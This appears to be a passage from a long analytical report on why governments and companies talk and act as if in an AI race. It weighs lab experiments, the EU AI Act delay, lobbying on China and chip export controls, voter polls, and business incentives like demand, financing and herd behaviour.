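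If the finding is right, it counts against the view that fear of irrelevance drives leaders, because the people who most resembled leaders stayed calm. Renshon replies that power is relative, so leaders who believe their country is in decline may feel weak even if they command an army. He suggests that this could help explain why Kaiser Wilhelm II worried so much about Germany's status when he had little reason to, and why China's leaders, who expect their country to keep rising, have sometimes held back from seeking more status.

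In a narrower version of this view, fear of losing relevance mainly affects leaders who think they are losing power. This version is more plausible but also easier to misuse, because anyone can explain a leader's behavior after the event by claiming that reckless leaders felt weak and calm ones felt powerful. A fair test would have to measure how powerful leaders felt before they acted.

The experiment also differs considerably from a technological race. Renshon threatened participants' standing among colleagues, then had them play an unrelated game to see whether the worry would carry over. A head of government who fears national decline is deciding about the thing that threatens their rank, and the stakes are much higher than the $10 in the experiment.

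### A laboratory race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported a study that looks much more like a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy".

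In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moved them forward by 1.5. The unsafe step also paid 1.4 units more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had taken unsafe steps risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had been unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had been unsafe in half the rounds.

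Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe steps. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe step about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later.

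They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made from the second round on. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rival. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe step were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe step after a rival's safe step would have had about a 65 percent chance after an unsafe one.

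The result for falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In that same version, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, with a p-value of 0.048, under the usual cutoff of 0.05. When the researchers left out what each player had done in the first round, the effect shrank and the p-value rose to 0.113. Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen safe steps. If a player had just taken an unsafe step and the rival a safe one, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Simpler versions that estimated one effect of position across all situations also found more unsafe play among players who were ahead, but the effect was not significant.

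Even the clearer finding may have little to do with fear, because players often earned more by copying an unsafe rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average under these rules, a player who is always safe against a rival who is always unsafe loses and earns 5.4 units. A player who is always unsafe ties and, allowing for the chance of a setback, can expect about 61 units at the 10 percent level, 27 at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent. Money could also explain recklessness in players who were far behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units each round for playing unsafely at no risk.

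The experiment therefore fits the rational view at least as well as the view that fear drives leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han infer a fear of falling behind from the moves players made. To separate the two explanations, they would need a version in which players who were behind gained nothing from unsafe steps except a better rank. They also warn that their coefficients are not causal, because each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the race. And since every player had a rival, the study cannot show how much having a rival changed players' behaviour.

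Its participants were also very unlike leaders. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were from South Africa. They played for a few pounds and, unlike a chief executive with a board or a president with voters, were accountable to no one. Renshon's results are shaky, but they give some reason to think that powerful people may react differently to the same threat.

### Europe and the delay of the AI Act

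Europe looks like a promising case for the narrower version of the view. Its leaders have long wanted it to be a major technological power, and they constantly hear that it is losing ground. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said, "Too often, I hear that Europe is late to the race", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*. She disagreed, because the race was "far from over". In the same address, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety, while this one was about action.

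She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that €50 billion would come from the EU and the rest from investors and industry, with the first EU money drawn from existing programmes. The speech presented AI as a race, and its claim that "global leadership is still up for grabs" could reflect either fear of irrelevance or a calculation that the gap was small enough to close.

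Nine months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Makers of these systems, which include software that screens job applicants, must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending law came into force six days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

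The official texts contain some language that can be read as fear of losing relevance. In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the European Commission wrote that the changes would help Europe "strengthen its position as the AI continent" and cited its aim of making the EU a global leader in AI. One passage in the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls for new technical standards "in order to enhance competitiveness and innovation". This language is fairly mild, and officials use it for many policies.

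The main reason in both documents is more mundane. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the same delays. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of TIC Council, which represents the companies that check compliance, said many member states had missed an August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, and that the system could not fully function until they did. Her members earn money from such checks, so they had little obvious reason to invent an excuse for postponing them.

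The original proposal also fits this explanation. It tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other tools. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* points out that the Commission could have started the duties early if these tools were ready. Officials who only wanted to free companies from the rules would be unlikely to ask for that power. The final law has fixed dates instead, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

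Lobbying may have mattered too. The Commission received 718 responses to its first consultations on digital rules and 513 to a later call for evidence, and its staff held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with interested parties. It reported broad support for simpler rules. Companies had plenty of chances to ask for relief, but this doesn't establish that the Commission would have kept the original date without their lobbying.

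Others suspected American pressure. Companies worldwide often follow EU rules, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect", and some commentators wondered whether a "Washington effect" was replacing it. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), thought this was overstated and described the proposal as "calibration, not capitulation". That was a lawyer's reading of a draft, so it is little evidence of what officials discussed privately with Washington.

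According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the new law did not suspend the duties on general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier companies such as OpenAI and Google build. If European leaders had been relaxing rules in a panic about losing the race for the most capable AI, these duties would have been an obvious place to start, and they would also have been an obvious target for American pressure. The law also added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse.

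This evidence against fear is not conclusive. The biggest makers of general-purpose models are American, so keeping those duties burdens Europe's rivals more than Europe. Its leaders may also worry less about building the best models than about whether European firms will use AI, and the high-risk rules affect many more of those firms than those duties do. But the Commission expected its changes to save only €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, less than 0.25 percent of the sum von der Leyen had announced in Paris. If officials hoped to protect Europe's rank this way, they must have been counting on much larger benefits that they did not quantify.

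The general theories don't help much in deciding, because the package can be made to fit several of them. Von der Leyen wanted Europe to lead, and it was falling short of that target. Greve's account would predict change in that situation, and the EU did change its rules. The Commission also moved supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to its own AI Office. That looks like the concentration of control that Staw and his co-authors expected under threat, though the Commission said its reason was consistency.

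Late standards are the best-documented cause of the delay, and they would have created a problem for the EU even if nobody in Brussels had thought about a race. Fear of falling behind may have affected how leaders responded, for instance by making them more willing to postpone the duties than to enforce them with temporary guidance. If European leaders ask for another delay even though the standards and authorities are in place well before the next deadline in December 2027, unreadiness will not explain the request.

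## The view that race talk serves ordinary political interests

Some scholars and journalists think most race talk is a patriotic way for leaders to ask for things they already wanted. For example, European officials had an administrative reason to delay the AI Act, but they could present the delay as a step towards leading the world in AI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If this view is right, leaders without a rival would make the same requests and justify them differently.

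### Threat inflation, budgets and lobbying

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as stronger or closer to success than the available evidence supports. It is easiest when the audience cannot check the claims. A senator who wants to know how good Chinese AI is will probably ask the people who build American AI, some of whom will benefit from an alarming answer. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. If the same thing is happening now, the most alarming claims should come from people who know more than their audience and stand to gain. Nearly all their errors should overstate the threat, and evidence that the rival is weak should do little to change what they say. They may sincerely believe their claims, since people can convince themselves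 of a threat when it benefits them.

Officials have a similar incentive, because an agency's importance depends partly on its budget. If this motive drives race talk, agencies should see races in their own fields and talk about them most when their budgets are being decided. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions. Two years later the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase is consistent with bureaucratic self-interest, but a department that had correctly identified a dangerous rival would also have asked for more money.

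Lobbyists need arguments when a bill, consultation or contract is pending. If race talk serves ordinary political interests, their race claims should cluster around these occasions and support what their clients already wanted. Companies with opposite interests should also cite the same rival to support opposite policies.

If leaders make race claims to serve ordinary political interests, the claims should follow the political calendar at home. If leaders are responding to a rival, as the rational view holds, the claims should rise and fall with what they learn about that rival. The two patterns overlap when a rival's success gives lobbyists a new argument, as DeepSeek's did in January 2025.

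### The China argument since 2017

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan, and companies soon put those fears to use.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in 2018 after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He began to describe China as a threat when he faced regulation, as the lobbying account predicts, but Chinese technology companies had also grown since his visit.

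Companies that sell to the military made the argument too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Wang's claim looks inflated if he was counting private investment, since Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But he may have meant government spending, which these figures don't measure.

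Opponents of AI safety rules then took up the argument. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the ban's supporters said the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Abiri, a law professor, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to get ahead. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple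 story.

OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025 is probably the best example. The Trump administration had asked for comments on its coming AI Action Plan, and OpenAI replied with a list of proposals and a warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to loosen copyright limits on training data.

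All of these would have been good for OpenAI even if China had never built an AI model. A company that trains on other people's books and articles saves money when it does not have to pay for them. But OpenAI could also reasonably believe that a rival with free access to the same books would have an advantage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. The institute is right that the firms benefit, but they could also believe what they say about the race.

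The history in Transformer is also limited because it covers only cases in which companies cited China while asking for something. It does not compare them with cases in which companies lobbied without mentioning China, or mentioned China when they wanted nothing, so it cannot show how closely the timing of race claims follows the timing of lobbying. It also does not establish that the argument worked. The Action Plan of July 2025 promised fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, much as OpenAI had asked, but several of Trump's AI appointees had come from technology investment and may have wanted these things already.

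A more systematic study of executives' language offers little help. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, identified 19 people with great power over AI, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk. He analysed 14 essays, book chapters and articles by seven of them, two each. He scored sentences for excessive faith in technology, such as promises of a near-utopian future, and subtracted a score for sentences that expressed doubt or proposed non-technical solutions. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, went from slightly sceptical in a 2020 article about the need to regulate AI to strongly enthusiastic in 2025.

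Executives' enthusiasm therefore grew as Washington lost interest in regulation, as one would expect if they write for political advantage. But AI also improved enormously over those years. Pérez-Urbina suggests that rivalry with China contributed to the change, along with technical breakthroughs and commercial competition, but his coding scheme has no category for rivals or races, so he could not measure how much rivalry mattered. He also warns against treating the scores as evidence of convictions, because authors adapt to their audience. One of Altman's two texts scored far higher than the other, though both date from 2024.

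### Opposite policies on chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As officials later came to expect AGI soon, they saw the controls as a way to stop China from developing it first. Amodei has called for tighter controls, arguing that China could surpass America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until 2026, argued that America would win the race if the world ran on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own chips. Even before Trump approved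 the H200 sales, his administration had angered national security experts by letting Nvidia resume selling another chip, the H20, to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes.

The companies' positions fit their businesses. Nvidia loses customers under the controls, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese companies that need them. Companies lobbying for their own interests would be expected to take these positions, so a leader's belief in a race is not enough to predict which policy that leader will choose.

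However, there is an innocent explanation. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between military and economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons would want to keep its best technology to itself, whereas one seeking economic supremacy would want to sell its technology everywhere before a rival does. People also disagree about how close AGI is. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Someone who agrees with him has less reason to give up chip sales to delay China by a year or two.

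Two honest people could cite the same race and want opposite policies. A company would look more self-interested if its idea of winning changed whenever its business did. For example, suspicion would be more justified if Nvidia had called for export controls when it had no Chinese customers, or if Anthropic stopped supporting them after it started selling chips.

The 2022 controls are difficult to explain as a favour to industry, because they stopped American companies from selling to a large market. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces them partly to officials who had worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and in the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded CSET. These officials had careers and budgets to consider, but it is hard to see what ordinary gain would have led them to oppose the chip industry. A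 real fear that China would get advanced AI explains their choice more easily.

### Why an interested speaker may still be right

People who sincerely believe in the race also lobby. Someone who thought that losing it would end American democracy would be negligent not to ask Congress for help, and would probably mention China often. Interests can also follow from beliefs. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to superintelligence. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to keep repeating the argument, but he made it before he started the fund, and a person who believed it would expect those investments to do well.

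A claim from a speaker who benefits from making it may be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator puts the chance that China is racing to AGI at 30 percent. A lobbyist who benefits from saying so would say it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false, so hearing it should raise the senator's estimate only to about 34 percent. An analyst with nothing to gain might say it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the analyst instead should raise the estimate to about 66 percent.

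Critics of the race have interests too, and their claims deserve the same discount. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the research centres in Transformer's account. The article also draws on a paper that its writer and Transformer's editor wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who is perhaps the best-known critic of the race story. Judging whether the threat is inflated requires evidence about China itself.

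### Whether China is racing to AGI

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Writing in The Wire China in 2025, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke said that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They also said that China's top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of major state investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. They thought the Chinese government mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy could move away from cheap exports.

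Chinese policy documents largely support this. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, focuses on putting AI to work across industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a country said to be racing to build AGI. The wording is also somewhat ambiguous, since the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

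The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and well placed to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence. It expresses doubt that America could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, since America could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

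Companies' stated ambitions are weak evidence that they are racing, and Chinese companies have far less money and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Anyone who discounts Altman's talk of a race because it attracts investment should discount Alibaba's talk of AGI for the same reason. However, published plans are poor evidence about secret programmes. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "in public", though they add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are also missing.

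The public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI but that the Chinese state has not made it a priority. Claims that Beijing is racing America to AGI therefore go beyond the evidence. OpenAI's more modest warning, that the Communist Party wants to overtake America by 2030, is close to the goal in the State Council's 2017 plan, although being "a world leader" is a weaker goal than being first. People exaggerate when they treat China's wish to lead in AI as proof that it seeks a decisive strategic advantage.

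Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees with the racers more about China's intentions than about the stakes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin takes a middle position. He thinks the competition is real and Washington's concerns are genuine, but that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of China could do more harm than the threat itself. An American official could accept all of this and still want to hurry, in case China's leaders change their minds.

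### What voters say they want

Politicians might also talk about a race because voters like to hear it. Most Americans do want their country to lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. Of these, 72 percent gave it at least a 6, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND, a research organisation, initiated the survey and funded it from its own income and donations.

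Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead. This is lower than the previous figure, but it does not show that enthusiasm fell, because Pew used verbal answers and another 34 percent chose "somewhat important". Pew also found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was, so a politician who warns about falling behind is telling many voters what they already think.

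But neither organisation reported asking what people would give up to lead. Polls that included a trade-off found different results. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might hand the lead to China, and more Republicans chose the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, a majority had also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so they cared about the race, but they cared more about the rules. Swartz works for Change Research and names no outside sponsor.

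Gallup found an even larger majority, but asked an easier question. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred speed. The question was easier because slower development is less frightening than losing to China, and mentioning data security probably made the rules more attractive. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists with Schmidt among those who seem to have shaped Biden's China strategy. The Project had no obvious reason to want voters to choose caution over speed.

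Other sponsors had more of a stake in the results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The pro-standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the other left all responsibility for illegal activity to users. Many people would readily choose the first option when the two are described this way. When the institute asked about federal oversight in other ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, so the wording affected the size of the majority, but a majority favored oversight each time. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers. The coalition wants stronger copyright protection, so the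 result in the headline suited its interests.

An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project offers some evidence on the other side. It found that a plurality of Americans considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater danger than rapid AI development at home. The project concluded that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position. A better test would be to ask two random groups the same question about regulation and mention China to only one of them.

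The desire to please voters therefore explains race claims fairly well, since most Americans want their country to lead and many think it is behind. It does not explain decisions to loosen the rules, most clearly the ban on state regulation. Supporters in Congress justified the ban by citing the race with China, but only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Politicians who followed opinion in their own party would have had little reason to support the ban.

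Voters may not care enough about AI for these opinions to decide an election, in which case politicians could favour donors instead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A candidate who wanted that money could vote for lighter rules, which are unpopular, and defend the vote by appealing to the more popular goal of American leadership.

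## The view that ordinary business incentives explain the conduct

Companies often rush to build in industries where nobody expects a winner. Shipping lines order too many ships when freight rates are high, and hotel chains open in the same resort in the same year. AI companies may be doing the same on a larger scale. If so, their executives would spend and talk much as they do now even without believing in a race.

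In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (buildings, chips and other long-lived assets), 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

### Expected demand

A company with more orders than it can fill has a reason to add capacity, whatever its competitors are doing. Google's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, doubled its revenue to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its parent company, Alphabet, had $567.7 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Amazon's executives told investors in October that their cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

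The investment bank Jefferies warned that the AI boom would most likely end in a massive destruction of American capital. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, replied that the company was short of capacity (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*). A firm that is turning customers away has reason to build another data centre even if it has no rival.

But some of those customers may be racing. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That spending is expected revenue for Anthropic's suppliers. If Anthropic signed those contracts because it feared losing a race, a supplier that builds to fill them is responding to ordinary demand, but that demand would shrink without the belief in a race. Some of the demand also comes from companies that suppliers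 partly own. Crux AI, a joint venture partly owned by Google, accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, as Rijo notes.

If companies invest according to what they expect to earn from AI, those that stand to gain more should invest more. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured each American company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in the use of AI models. Capital spending growth was about 9 percent higher for a company one standard deviation more exposed than average. The paper found no such link for exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

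This fits the demand explanation, but a share price also rises when investors are merely enthusiastic, and enthusiasm makes it cheaper to raise money. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between how deeply large American companies had adopted AI and how much they invested. The two results are compatible, because a company can use AI in everything it does and rent all of it. The paper also found that fewer than six firms accounted for the technology sector's enormous spending. Averages over hundreds of companies are therefore weak evidence about the conduct of the few executives in question.

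### Cheap capital and high share prices

A data centre that returns 8 percent a year is worth building if financing costs 6 percent, but not if it costs 10 percent. A high share price also makes it cheaper to raise money. A company whose stock trades at $200 can raise $1 billion by issuing 5 million shares, but at $100 it has to issue 10 million, so its existing owners give up twice as much of the company.

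Investors were generous until autumn 2026. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of share gains over the previous year. The large technology companies could have ignored the market's mood when they paid for their data centres out of their own profits, but this is no longer true. Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 percent of its operating cash flow. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 percent in a year.

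If cheap money was driving the spending, companies should cut back when money becomes expensive, and those that borrow most should cut first.

### Managers who fear being wrong alone

The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) how managers might copy each other's investments against their own judgement. Their argument depends on what a board can learn about a manager from a failure.

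Suppose a project gains $100 million in a boom and loses $150 million in a bust, and the two are equally likely. Half of all managers are able and half are guessing, but nobody knows which are which, including the managers. Able managers all see the same evidence, which correctly predicts a boom or bust 80 percent of the time. The other managers' predictions are independent of one another and right half the time.

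Ann decides first, and her evidence looks good. She may be skilled or only guessing, so her evidence has a 65 percent chance of being right. At those odds the project is worth $12.5 million on average, and she invests. Ben decides next, and his evidence looks bad. It is exactly as reliable as Ann's, so the two cancel out and the chance of a boom returns to 50 percent. The project would now lose $25 million on average, so Ben's shareholders would want him to stay out.

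Ben, however, cares about what his board will think of him afterwards. If boards assume that managers act on their own evidence, they will judge him like this:

| Outcome | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben both right | 65% |
| Ben right, Ann wrong | 53% |
| Ann and Ben both wrong | 46% |
| Ben wrong, Ann right | 13% |

The last figure is so low because able managers see the same evidence, so Ann and Ben could not have disagreed if both were able. That leaves three equally common pairings. In 100 cases of each, Ben is wrong and Ann is right 10 times when only Ben is able, 40 times when only Ann is able, and 25 times when both are guessing. Ben is able in only 10 of those 75 cases.

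If Ben stays out, he will be right or wrong alone, and his rating will average 33 percent. If he copies Ann, they will be right or wrong together, and his rating will average about 55 percent. So he invests, even though he expects the project to lose money. If boards eventually realise that managers in Ben's position always copy, they will learn nothing about him from his agreement with Ann, and his rating will stay at 50 percent, which is still better than 33.

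Neither manager is in a race. Ben would not mind if Ann's company did better than his, as long as he didn't look foolish. He would also stop investing if his peers stopped, even if a company outside that group kept going. Managers can also have a better reason to copy a competitor than the fear of looking foolish. If Microsoft orders more chips, for example, it may know something about customers that Meta doesn't.

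There is little evidence that AI executives herd to protect their reputations. *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing* (Dunham, 2026) describes a survey in which most chief executives feared investing too little in AI. Cisco, which ran the survey, sells networking equipment and benefits from that fear. The executives could also have been afraid of a rival or of losing customers. The reputational explanation fits a hired chief executive much better than it fits Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes and so cannot easily be dismissed by its board. Yet Meta has raised its spending along with the other companies.

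### Claims made to attract investors

Companies have long made claims about fashionable technologies because investors reward them with higher share prices. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percent more than would otherwise have been expected, and companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as the rest. Cooper and other colleagues found that after the crash, investors rewarded companies for dropping such names. In December 2017, a drinks company called Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. The prospect of a higher share price gave these companies a reason to change their names whether or not they had a rival.

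Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, looked for the same behaviour in AI by comparing what about 2,300 Chinese listed companies said about AI with what they invested from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored talk by how often a company used AI terms in its reports and presentations, and raised the score when the pictures beside the text were generic. Their investment index combined patents, software and data spending recorded as assets, and the share of pay that went to technical staff.

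Companies that talked more about AI later invested more. One standard deviation more talk went with 0.052 standard deviations more investment in the next quarter. Because these companies may have differed from the others in other ways, Wen and Guo also compared each company with itself over time. In that comparison, the figure fell to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment.

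Share returns in the days around an earnings announcement were about 1.3 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of such talk, but there was no detectable gain over the next 180 days. Companies that talked a great deal and invested little had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse, which suggests that they were following investors' tastes.

Wen and Guo may have missed some real investment. Their index captures research and software in general more than AI, and they looked only a year ahead. They also left out technology companies, and the frontier companies present the opposite puzzle because they do invest.

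Even so, the wish to attract investors could explain the spending as well as the talk if investors reward both. In 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would invest "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI data centres, and its shares jumped at once. Keegan concluded in *Zuckerberg* that investors were more worried about companies spending too little than too much.

### Whether underinvesting is the greater risk

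In July 2024 Sundar Pichai told analysts that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically higher than overinvesting", and that "not investing to be in the front" had a much larger downside, the NZ Herald reported. The first claim can be true even of a company with no rivals, although commentators often take remarks like this as a sign of race thinking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre costs $10 billion and earns a profit of $5 billion if demand for AI arrives. If demand doesn't arrive, Google can use most of the equipment for search and YouTube, and loses $2 billion. Google should build if it thinks the chance of demand is above about 29 percent. A young company with no other use for the equipment might lose the whole $10 billion, so it should build only if the chance is above about 67 percent.

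Pichai has given this reason himself. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes a similar statement, in which he added that even if Google turned out to be overinvesting, the infrastructure would be widely useful to it and would last a long time. His remark about being in front is harder to explain by ordinary business incentives. On the view that leaders respond rationally to a rival, the remark describes what a company loses by coming second. Someone who thinks leaders fear irrelevance would point out that being in front means ranking above others. The political explanation fits the remark least well, because Pichai was speaking to analysts, who cannot relax any rules.

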